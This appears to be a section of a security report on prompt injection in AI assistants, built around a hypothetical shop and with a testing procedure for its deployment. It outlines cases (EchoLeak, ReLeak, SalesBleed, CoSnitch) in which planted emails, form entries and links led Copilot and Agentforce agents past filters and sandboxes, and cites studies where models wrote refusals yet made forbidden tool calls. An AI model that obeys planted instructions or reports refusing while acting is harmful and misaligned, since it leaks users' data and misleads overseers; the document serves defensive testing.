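The first two rows come from Infosecurity Magazine and the last from Invicti. The row on excessive agency is based on a statement by Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sponsors the OWASP project, in OWASP's September announcement. Bargury calls excessive agency the risk on which expert opinion most clearly matches the record.

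OWASP explains the gap on prompt injection by saying that teams fight it hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could mean that the defences work and few attacks succeed, in which case the low count is correct but doesn't reflect the effort spent on defence. It could also mean that attacks succeed and nobody records them, in which case the count is too low.

The second possibility is easier to see as a multiplication:

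recorded incidents = incidents × share noticed × share made public × share with the cause identified

With invented figures, an attack that is five times as common as an accident can end up with an eighth as many records:

| | Injected instructions | Accidental disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 200 |
| Noticed | 20% | 80% |
| Made public | 10% | 50% |
| Cause identified | 50% | 100% |
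| Recorded incidents | 10 | 80 |

There are reasons to expect differences in this direction. A successful attack often ends with a harmless-looking answer, as Lan and colleagues found, so a victim like Hanne would see nothing to complain about. A company that repairs its own assistant usually doesn't have to publish the flaw, whereas EU law requires companies to report many breaches of personal data to a regulator. If Hanne's phone number turns up in a stranger's inbox, the disclosure is obvious, but nobody can establish that a seller's note caused it unless someone kept the note and a record of the tool calls that followed. The project left out 1,075 records (14%) for lack of detail, and injections may be over-represented among them.

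This also helps explain why the vote and the record agree on sensitive information disclosure. The category is defined by a result, so it can include leaks with any cause, including injections that nobody recognised. Many of its cases need no attacker. In the typical case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, a user accidentally enters sensitive data and the system then exposes it to somebody else. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the practitioners who voted had probably read many of the same public reports.

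Another possible explanation for the gap is that practitioners overrate prompt injection because researchers demonstrate it so often. The incident record can't show which explanation is right, since the count would be low under either. The shop needs to test for both injection and disclosure, whichever ranks higher, because injection is a cause and disclosure is a result.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

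Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's work emails, chats and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email from an outsider could make it leak data from these sources without the employee clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier and its filter for outside links, and warns that the technique might work on other assistants that retrieve documents.

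The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it before the researchers published, and SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that nobody had exploited it outside research.

A year and a half later the same team, by then part of the company Cato Networks, had found three more. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack begins with an unread email, which Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary work question. The attacks differ in how the data leaves. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the date of each fix and says that Cato reported all three flaws between July 29 and August 20, which puts limits on how long Microsoft took:

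| How data left | Date of fix | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran | September 17 | 28–50 |
| A link in a document that Copilot saved | November 11 | 83–105 |
| The address of an image | November 15 | 87–109 |

Microsoft's protection against injected instructions stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks. In the attack that used code, a second defence also failed. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that this block was documented but did not hold. Microsoft believed that a network route out of the sandbox was closed when it was open, even in a widely used product. The same kind of mistake would also undo the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES.

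Cato knows of no exploitation by anyone else. The summary above Faisal's article credits Microsoft with the stronger claim that no customers were affected, but the article itself reports only Cato's statement.

### SalesBleed

The SalesBleed attack works much like the seller's note in the shop. Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to run AI agents on their customer records, and many have a public web form that turns enquiries into new records. Researchers at Zenity found that instructions submitted through the form could make an agent send out other records when it later processed the enquiry. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attacker needed no login and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

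Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. It could have extracted anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The risk to personal data therefore depended more on the tool's permissions than on what the researchers chose to extract.

The response that failed was Trusted URLs, a filter that redacts agents' links to destinations the company hasn't approved. Salesforce had added it in response to an earlier flaw, ForcedLeak, which Noma Security found and which also exposed customer records through indirect injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* described the flaw in 2025. Willison (2025) explains that Salesforce already limited where its pages could load images from, but the list of permitted sites still contained an expired domain. The researchers registered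 the domain and received the data there. Salesforce corrected the list before introducing Trusted URLs.

SalesBleed got around that filter by sending data through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Zenity reported it in June 2026, and Salesforce closed the gap on August 18. Poireault's article doesn't mention criminals using SalesBleed, or anyone checking whether they had.

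### CoSnitch

Varonis, another security company, found three connected weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot and named them CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that clicking a crafted link could trigger instructions that sent out whatever the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions. If the victim had connected their email, file storage or calendar, the attacker could also have reached passwords in messages, stored files and appointments.

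Copilot explained why it was declining each request, and the researchers used the explanations to work out how its defences operated. The shop's assistant might similarly reveal a defence by telling Derek that it can't refund more than €100 without a member of staff. This does little harm if code enforces the limit, as it did in Mellafe Zuvic's test of ScopeGate. Explanations are more useful to an attacker when the defence is the model's own judgement, because the attacker can argue with each reason.

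One of the weaknesses allowed a web page that Copilot summarised to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. Changing passwords and ending sessions did not remove them. A company that treated the incident like a stolen password would therefore leave the instructions in place. It would also have to inspect and clear the memory.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

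### What the vendors changed

| Case | Data within reach | What failed | What the vendor changed | Known use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Work emails, chats and files | Injection classifier and link filter | Not public | None |
| SalesBleed | Customer records, including contacts | Link filter | The link filter | Not reported |
| CoSnitch | Chats, memory and connected accounts | Refusal | Not public | None |
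| ReLeak | Work emails, chats and files | Injection filter and, in one attack, the sandbox | Probably the three outbound routes | None |

Salesforce changed how data could get out in 2025 and again in 2026. Microsoft probably made the same kind of change to stop ReLeak. The three attacks that Microsoft fixed all began with the same kind of email, so a better model or injection filter could have stopped them together. Microsoft fixed them on three different dates, which suggests that its engineers worked on each way out for the data separately.

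TechRadar speculates that Microsoft responded to CoSnitch by telling Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails, but there is no confirmation either way. That change alone would make the guardrails harder to map without strengthening them.

Vulnerability records don't help much with such questions. When a product runs on the vendor's servers, customers have nothing to install, and the record may include little more than that. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an entry for a different flaw, states that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". A customer who wants to know whether the vendor changed a filter or a permission has to ask the vendor or test the product again.

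Blocking a route through which data can leave is a reasonable repair because it works even if the model still follows the injected instruction, and a vendor can often do it without making the assistant less useful. But the vendor has to find every route. Faisal describes how Copilot's new abilities to show images, save files and run code each gave data another way to leave. Salesforce's filter covered the links it was designed for but missed a different kind of traffic. If the shop lets its assistant produce PDF invoices next year, its rule about email recipients won't cover a link inside an invoice.

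Narrower permissions would limit the damage from leaks by any route, including routes nobody has found. An agent that handles a new enquiry in Salesforce may need that enquiry and a few related records, but probably not the size of every deal. There is no sign that either vendor reduced what its assistant could read. This would be hard for Microsoft, because people use Copilot for its ability to search everything they have at work. It is easier for the shop, because its order lookup can leave out the fields that a request doesn't need.

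The same kind of flaw has also returned after earlier fixes. The Next Web describes two more attacks on Copilot products, Reprompt and SearchLeak, which required one click. Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and fixed it in January 2026. SearchLeak, disclosed in June 2026, worked on the enterprise search product despite its additional guardrails. According to The Next Web, prompt injection makes old, well-understood web vulnerabilities dangerous again. An attacker exploiting a bug in how a page loads images used to need some other way to get the data, but an assistant can now fetch the data and put it in the image's address.

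### What "no known exploitation" is worth

No evidence has emerged that criminals used any of the four flaws. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Let u be the chance, before anybody looks, that criminals used a flaw, and d the chance that a search would have revealed it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that they used it is

u(1 − d) / (u(1 − d) + 1 − u)

Suppose the chance u that someone exploited the flaw is 20% before anyone searches for victims. If a search would detect 90% of such cases, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would detect only 30%, the chance is still about 15%. Cato and Varonis can search public reports and their own customers' traffic, but Microsoft has the server logs. A statement from Microsoft describing which logs it had searched, and how far back, would therefore be much more informative than a researcher's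 statement that they know of no victims.

Incident databases can also overstate the number of attacks by recording security research as harm. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers flaws that the company Capsule Security discovered in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. The entry's AI-generated summary names the researchers and mentions the patches but identifies no victim, yet the monitor classed the event as direct harm and treated the flaws as "exploited in practice".

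The number of entries also depends on how vulnerabilities are numbered. CoSnitch, which combined three weaknesses, received one number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, while ReLeak, which comprised three attacks, received three. Two of ReLeak's numbers still had no full record when Faisal's article appeared. Delays in disclosure also affect the count. OWASP published its list in early August 2026, before SalesBleed, CoSnitch and ReLeak were disclosed, although Microsoft had known about CoSnitch since December 2025.

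A single case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. ReLeak showed that a supplier's word doesn't prove a sandbox has no way out, and SalesBleed showed that an approved list of links doesn't prove data can't leave. Severity scores rate how bad a flaw could be, not how often it is exploited, so EchoLeak could score 9.3 without a known victim.

Case reports can't show how common such failures are, because they don't record how many assistants attackers tried or how often the attacks failed. The organisers of a red-team competition, by contrast, can count every attempt. Security companies publish the attacks that worked, and they have good reason to choose products with millions of users, partly because they sell protection for those products. Five named sets of flaws in Copilot products within a year and a half may mean that Copilot is unusually prone to leaks, or just that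 researchers spend far more time on it than on a kitchen shop's support chat.

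## Checking the responses in a deployed assistant

Copilot's sandbox had a documented block on network access, but one of the ReLeak attacks still got data out. The shop's documentation describes an ownership check, a rule on email recipients and alerts to staff. To find out whether these work, the shop has to test the assistant its customers will use. The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project from the OWASP top-ten lists, sets out a procedure in its guide *AI security testing*.

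### The procedure in nine steps

The guide's procedure is for prompt injection, but the shop can use it for all three of its tests:

1. Collect known attacks from a public source or a testing tool. The testers set aside any attack whose success the shop would accept, such as one that only produces a silly poem, and keep it in case the shop changes its mind.
2. Tailor the attacks to the product. A public collection contains nothing about order 4417, so the testers add attempts to get Hanne's address, reach her order and misuse the email tool.
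3. Pair each input with a detector, meaning an automatic check for whether that particular attack worked. Send the input through the same entrance as customers' messages, so that the shop's filters take part in the test.
4. For indirect injection, send the planted text along its normal route. The testers submit a seller's note through the sellers' own form, because pasting it into the chat would bypass any filter on the way.
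5. Vary the wording and format. This mostly tests the filters, and the guide gives a good result little weight when the possible harm is severe, since attackers have tools for rewording too.
6. Run everything several times, with the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings of the live product.
7. Look at each success and judge how much harm it would do.
8. Decide whether the shop can accept that harm, given how likely the attack is. The guide tells testers to assume that attackers know every attack in the set, and not to dismiss a severe outcome because it was rare.
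9. Repeat the test regularly, at least before each deployment, and update the attacks and detectors.

The shop can't follow step 6 completely, because a test could refund real money. It can instead run an exact copy of the live assistant, except that the email tool connects to a test mail server and the refund tool uses the payment provider's test mode. The shop should record both differences in the written results.

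The detectors in step 3 can be too broad. One of the guide's examples asks for a phone number and then searches the response for any series of digits. In the shop, that search would flag every order number and delivery date. A canary record makes the check much more precise, because the tester knows which number to look for and nobody has a legitimate reason to send it to Derek.

Canaries can also show where a leak came from. The testers give Hanne one phone number in the order database and a different one in her old support chats. If the second number appears in Derek's chat, the leak came from the search through old chats. Before the attacks begin, the testers send one canary through each channel to confirm that the detector finds it, because a broken detector would miss leaks and make the assistant look safe.

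Testers should report results as rates, such as 2 leaks in 300 runs, instead of a single pass or fail. OWASP AI Exchange also calls for a list of what the testers left out, and treats any untested route into the system as a finding. The shop's list might include notes in other languages, the names sellers choose for their shops, and the cheaper model that takes over at busy times.

### Testing the tools and the retriever without the model

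Suppose Derek asks for Hanne's order in 300 runs and the model declines every time without making a tool call. The chat results look excellent, but the ownership check never ran, so the results would be the same if the check didn't exist.

For this reason, the guide has testers send prepared tool calls directly to the software that controls access. A rule that exists only in the system prompt has no effect without the model, so the test exposes it. The shop can send the permitted and forbidden calls for Derek and the staff member described earlier. It should add a call that comes from Derek's login but names Hanne as the customer. If the lookup runs, the tool is taking the customer's identity from the model instead of the login.

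Repeating a call to ordinary code adds little. Testers learn more by changing the circumstances, for instance by using an expired login or sending two refund requests at the same time.

The shop also needs to test its retriever, the software that searches old support chats and help articles for text to put into the context. The testers search with Derek's access rights and check the results. If the results include one of Hanne's chats, the retriever has failed, even if the model would not have used that chat. In the guide's words, "the data has already left the trust boundary". By then, Hanne's chat may have gone to the company that hosts the model and into a log. It also stays in the context, so a later question from Derek could still reveal it.

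If the assistant does not follow a malicious instruction planted in a help article, it may have resisted the instruction, or the retriever may never have found the article. The testers should first confirm that the article reaches the context. They should also plant instructions in articles that rank low in the search, since later sorting can move those articles up. Finally, they should delete one of Hanne's chats and search again, because a copy may remain in the search index or a cache.

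### Refusals

A refusal passes only if the assistant disclosed nothing and made no forbidden tool call. A polite apology is weak evidence of either.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with mock tools and planted personal data, and recorded the final answer and the tool calls separately. Even with instructions to verify authorisation before calling any tool, the models refused in the answer but made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 attacked runs. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

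These models are no longer current, and in most of the simulated workplaces any call to a sensitive data tool counted as forbidden. Some models may also have fetched the data but then not used it. That would still be a failure for the shop, because Hanne's record would already be in the context of Derek's chat.

Other experiments had similar results. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it declined in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across all eight models tested when a request moved from conversation to tool use. A supplier's chat refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of how the shop's assistant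 will use its refund tool.

Checking only the tool calls can also mislead a tester. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven small open models with a tool for fetching web pages. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls made in response to harmful requests, so a tester who read only the responses could have missed those calls. But Mistral-7B would have been rated the safest of the seven on tool calls alone, because it seldom called the tool. It gave a harmful answer from its training in 64.5% of the runs without a call.

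The shop has to search for Hanne's canaries in the answer and in the arguments of every tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira describe runs in which GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with placeholders in its answer but put the real values into a tool call. The wording of a refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss Hanne's order from Tuesday, Derek learns that she placed an order that day.

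*COPEX* (2026), a test of assistants that connect to outside tools, sensibly counts an attack as successful if the forbidden calls took place, even if the final answer objects to it. The shop should also distinguish blocked calls from refusals. If the model requested Hanne's order and the ownership check stopped the request, the check worked but the model failed to refuse.

### Blocks

A block has worked if the attack changed no records and sent no data out. The testers copy the database before each run and compare it with the copy afterwards, then check the payment provider's test account and the test mail server. They should check again once any queued jobs have finished, because a refund may go out ten minutes after the chat has ended. They also need a record of network traffic, since SalesBleed got data out through DNS lookups, which a mail server would not have shown.

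The error message is also worth checking. If the ownership check rejects the lookup with a message that order 4417 belongs to Hanne Vos, the model receives her name and may include it in its response.

Attempts and completed actions need separate counts. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on software that blocked forbidden calls and redacted personal data, the share of runs that leaked personal data fell in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. The models tried forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about ten points. Without the leak count, an operator would have concluded that the software was useless. It also needs the attempt count to know how heavily it depends on that software.

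### Alerts, and when a successful attack is acceptable

Step 8 of the guide makes an exception for attacks that succeed but set off an alert. The testers may consider how the response and its timing would limit the damage. If the shop then accepts the remaining risk, the test counts as passed.

The exception makes sense only if the harm can still be prevented or undone when somebody reacts:

time to detect + time to reach a person + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

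Suppose the payment provider holds every refund for two hours. If the alert goes out after 2 minutes, a member of staff reads it 6 minutes later, and cancelling takes another 20, the refund is cancelled after 28 minutes, before the money leaves. An email containing Hanne's address can't be recalled after two seconds, so no alert is fast enough to make that leak acceptable.

The only way to measure the middle term is to set off an alert without warning the people who should respond. It's best to do this at an inconvenient time, such as Sunday night, when an alert may sit unread. The test ends when somebody has cancelled the refund or locked the account, because the alert alone doesn't stop anything. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or a long series of requests leads human reviewers to approve things they would normally reject.

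### Logs

Testers can check whether a log is complete by comparing it with records that the assistant doesn't control. If the test mail server received 412 messages and the log lists 409, three emails went out unrecorded. Testers can also give a colleague 20 log entries without the chats and ask what happened in each run. The colleague should be able to tell a refusal from a blocked lookup and identify the login and rule involved.

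According to the guide, testers should also verify that an assistant under attack cannot suppress or alter its logs. In the shop, the software around the model should write the log, and the accounts the assistant's tools use should not have permission to edit or delete entries. The testers can use those accounts to try editing and deleting entries. They should also make a tool crash halfway through a task, since logging code sometimes runs only after a task succeeds.

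Canaries make the privacy check simple. After the test, the testers search the logs for Hanne's phone numbers and address. Any hit means the logs contain unnecessary personal data.

### An acceptance test for the shop

The shop uses an acceptance test to decide whether a product may go live, so it sets its limits in writing before seeing the results. It allows no leaks or unauthorised refunds in any run, except where an alert would stop the harm in time, and wants false blocks below 2%.

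The testers prepare 60 cases for each of the three tests and run each case five times, starting from a fresh copy of the database. They also prepare 60 ordinary requests, such as Hanne asking where her dish is. The guide calls this positive testing. The results below are invented:

| Test | Runs | Runs in which the model requested a forbidden call | Runs with a forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
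| PII extraction | 300 | 11 | 0 |
| Tool privilege escalation, through the chat | 300 | 37 | 0 |
| Tool privilege escalation, calling the tools directly | 24 | – | 1 |
| Exfiltration through tool outputs | 300 | 14 | 2 |

| Ordinary requests | Runs | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases | 300 | 9 |

In 11 runs of the extraction test, the model tried to look up Hanne's order for Derek, and the ownership check stopped it each time. None of her canaries reached him. A tester also read 50 of the transcripts for reworded details that an exact search would miss, and found none.

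The chat runs produced no unauthorised refunds, but the direct calls did. Two €90 refund requests for the same order, sent at the same moment, both went through because each check ran before the other refund was on record. An alert followed, and on a weekday staff cancelled the second refund within 28 minutes. On Sunday night nobody read the alert for five hours, and the provider had released the money long before then. The exception for detected attacks therefore doesn't apply, and the shop has to repair the refund tool or have staff monitor the alerts around the clock.

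In the exfiltration test, the model followed a planted instruction in 14 runs and requested an email to an outsider. The rule on recipients blocked all 14. The two failures happened without an attacker, when the assistant wrote to the courier about a late parcel and included Hanne's email address, which the courier didn't need. The rule allowed this because the courier is a permitted recipient. The shop can fix this by having code fill in a fixed message with the parcel number and delivery address.

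The false-block rate is 3%, above the shop's limit. At 2,000 requests a day, about 60 customers would be wrongly blocked each day. Most of the nine false blocks happened because the ownership check compared email addresses and the customers had changed theirs since ordering. Comparing internal customer numbers instead would solve this without weakening the check.

Published false-alarm rates are similar. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the rules for forbidden calls flagged 147 of 3,887 legitimate requests, or 3.8%. With the same rules, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Gupta and colleagues found rates of 1.4% to 3.4% with their own rules. Some of these alarms may be reasonable. In one case, a user asked for a single setting, and DeepSeek V3.2 retrieved it and then requested the entire configuration. Blocking an unnecessary call may do no harm,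 so testers should check whether the customer got what they asked for.

### What no failures in 300 runs can show

The extraction test found no leaks in 300 runs, but the true rate could still be above zero. If each run leaks with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

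p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives 0.99%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As the first section showed, a persistent attacker still has a good chance of succeeding even when the rate is that low.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

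The shop ran each of 60 cases five times, so its runs were not fully independent. If all five runs of a case always ended the same way, the test would provide only 60 independent results, and the limit would be 4.9%. The actual limit lies somewhere between that and the earlier figure. Cartagena and Teixeira make the same point about their own three runs per set-up, which share a model and a scenario and so make the results look more certain than they are. To estimate the overall rate, the shop would do better to write 300 different requests and run each once. Repeating a case helps show whether a particular attack works reliably.

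The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. It doesn't cover the adaptive attackers described earlier.

### What Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak can verify

Testing tools can automatically send thousands of inputs and sort the results. Their ability to confirm a forbidden action depends on the data their graders receive. Graders are the programs or models that determine whether an attack succeeded.

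Promptfoo recommends testing the whole application, with its tools and filters, in an environment close to production. It has tests for the two kinds of broken authorisation. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the security company NVISO ran these tests on a deliberately weak assistant that relied on the model to enforce permissions. Promptfoo reported that 93.33% of cases passed, but manual review found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. The percentages imply 15 cases, so the grader missed one of only two failures.

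In the failed case that NVISO shows, the grader based its verdict on the assistant's claim to have retrieved a document. Such a claim may be false, so the shop should check the database and mail server itself, in addition to using Promptfoo's verdicts.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, works well for long conversations in which an attacking model adjusts its approach. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), written with OWASP AI Exchange, found that PyRIT can score what a model writes about using a tool but can't observe the actual call. It also doesn't model permissions or an agent's internal state. A team can connect PyRIT to other software that records these things, but this takes extra work.

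The evaluation includes a sample test plan for tool misuse that checks only whether the answer is a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira's results suggest that such a plan could count a run as safe even when a forbidden call had gone through. The plan also sets a target of an attack success rate below 5%, and its sample output shows no successful attacks in 20 attempts. As the table above shows, 20 clean runs are still consistent with a rate of almost 14%, and it would take 59 to support a rate below 5%.

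Garak, a scanner from Nvidia, checks models for a wide range of known weaknesses. According to the consultancy Rubinlake, summarising garak's FAQ, it covers only a few cases of injection through retrieved text and has only one module for testing agents. That module, described in garak's *agent breaker*, attacks an assistant's tools and uses a language model to judge each output, counting partial success as success. The module is useful for finding weak tools, but it can't show whether an action took effect, such as whether a refund reached the payment provider.

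| Tool | Useful in the shop for | What the shop has to verify separately |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Testing extraction and authorisation through the whole application | Whether the lookup or refund took place |
| PyRIT | Persistent customers who change their approach | Tool calls, permissions and changes in the database |
| garak | A broad first scan of a new model | The shop's own permissions and most retrieval routes |

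None of these tools can confirm from a chat that an alert reached anyone. Older comparisons of the tools can also be out of date. OWASP AI Exchange's tool reviews, from 2024, list none of the five generative AI tools as testing for data disclosure, but Promptfoo now has several such tests.

### How often automated graders are wrong

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much garak's results depend on the grader. It compared garak's default graders, mostly searches for fixed phrases, with a language model on the same attacks and answers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories. In those 22, the default graders were right 72% of the time and the language model 89%. These accuracy figures are approximate because a separate model, GPT-5.2, judged which grades were correct, and it agreed with a human on 93% of 200 answers.

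The default grader was still more accurate in a category called leak replay, which tests whether a model reproduces known text. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% to 79% for three language models. This result favours searching for the exact text of Hanne's canaries over asking a model whether the answer looks like a leak.

Other comparisons give similar error rates. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a model judge with human experts on 270 answers. The judge missed 26 violations, and the published figures imply that this is about 13% of all violations. The paper reports that the judge missed one violation in ten, but 26 is 9.6% of all the answers, including those without violations.

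| Study | Grader | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erez and colleagues | garak's default graders | GPT-5.2 | 72% |
| Erez and colleagues | Grok-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | 89% |
| Nawal and colleagues | GPT-4o | A human, 400 answers | 86% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | A model judge | Human experts, 270 answers | 87% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5, 538 answers | 97% |

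The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues' grader also only had to recognise refusals, which is easier than judging harm.

A grader can report a nearly correct attack success rate while misjudging which attacks succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 answers, of which humans had labelled 48 as successful attacks. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 others, for a total of 58. Its rate was about one percentage point too high, but more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong. A developer who tried to fix the flagged cases would have spent most of the effort on false alarms.

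The choice of grader can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak test from 2024 in which a grader with fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False alarms are an especially large problem when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the chance that the grader flags a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a harmless answer. The share of flags that are correct is

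πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

For common phrase-matching graders, the paper gives roughly η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3. If 3 of the shop's 300 runs were real leaks, such a grader would flag about 92 runs, and fewer than 3 of the flags would be correct. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a grader that never flagged anything would be right in 297 of the 300 runs. Microsoft's *scorer metrics*, part of PyRIT's documentation, warns that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other.

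A team can measure its own grader's accuracy instead of relying on published figures. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that PyRIT's developers had people label several hundred examples after noticing that their graders sometimes flagged harmless answers that sounded dangerous and missed harmful ones wrapped in polite disclaimers. Users can run their own graders on the same examples. Garak publishes similar measurements, though not yet for all its detectors (*Detector Quality Metrics*). The shop should also label some of its own transcripts, including a random sample of those the grader passed, because reviewing only flagged transcripts can't reveal a missed leak.

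The shop can also give the grader less to decide. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a test of indirect injection, uses code to check the recorded tool calls and sent emails, and uses a language model only when the outcome is free text. The model reads a single extracted field, such as the body of an email, and answers a yes-or-no question three times. The majority answer counts. The shop could copy this method with one change. In that test, a check that crashes counts as false, which for an attack check means that the attack failed. An acceptance test should treat a crash as a missing result and repeat the run.

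### When to test again

A result applies to the version that the shop tested. The guide's minimum is a test before each deployment, but an assistant can change without one, for instance when a supplier updates the model. Promptfoo describes how the chat company Discord required an evaluation for every change to a prompt or workflow of its assistant. For the shop, the following changes should each trigger a new test:

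- a new model version, including the fallback for busy times
- new instructions, filters or policy rules
- a new tool, a new field in a tool output or a change in permissions
- a new source of text, such as customer reviews
- a newly published attack that might work on the shop's set-up

Not every change needs all 300 runs of every test. The direct calls to the tools take little time and compute, so they can run automatically whenever a developer changes the code. A new model affects refusals and the handling of sellers' notes, so it justifies running the full set.

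After a fix, the testers first repeat the case that failed, then run the rest, including the ordinary requests. A stricter rule for refunds might stop the duplicate payment but also block customers who return two items from the same order. The testers should also write some new cases, because the developers have seen the old ones.

Changing the grader also requires a new measurement. Song's team stores each grader's results with its instructions, model and settings, because changing any of these can change the verdicts. If the shop switches to a new grading model and its measured leak rate falls from 2% to 1%, it should run the new grader on the old transcripts before concluding that the assistant has improved.

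Between tests, Hanne and Derek can stay in the live database, as long as the shop leaves them out of its sales figures. Nobody has a reason to write to Hanne's address or call her number. If she gets a message or call that no test explains, her record has left the system, and other records probably have too.
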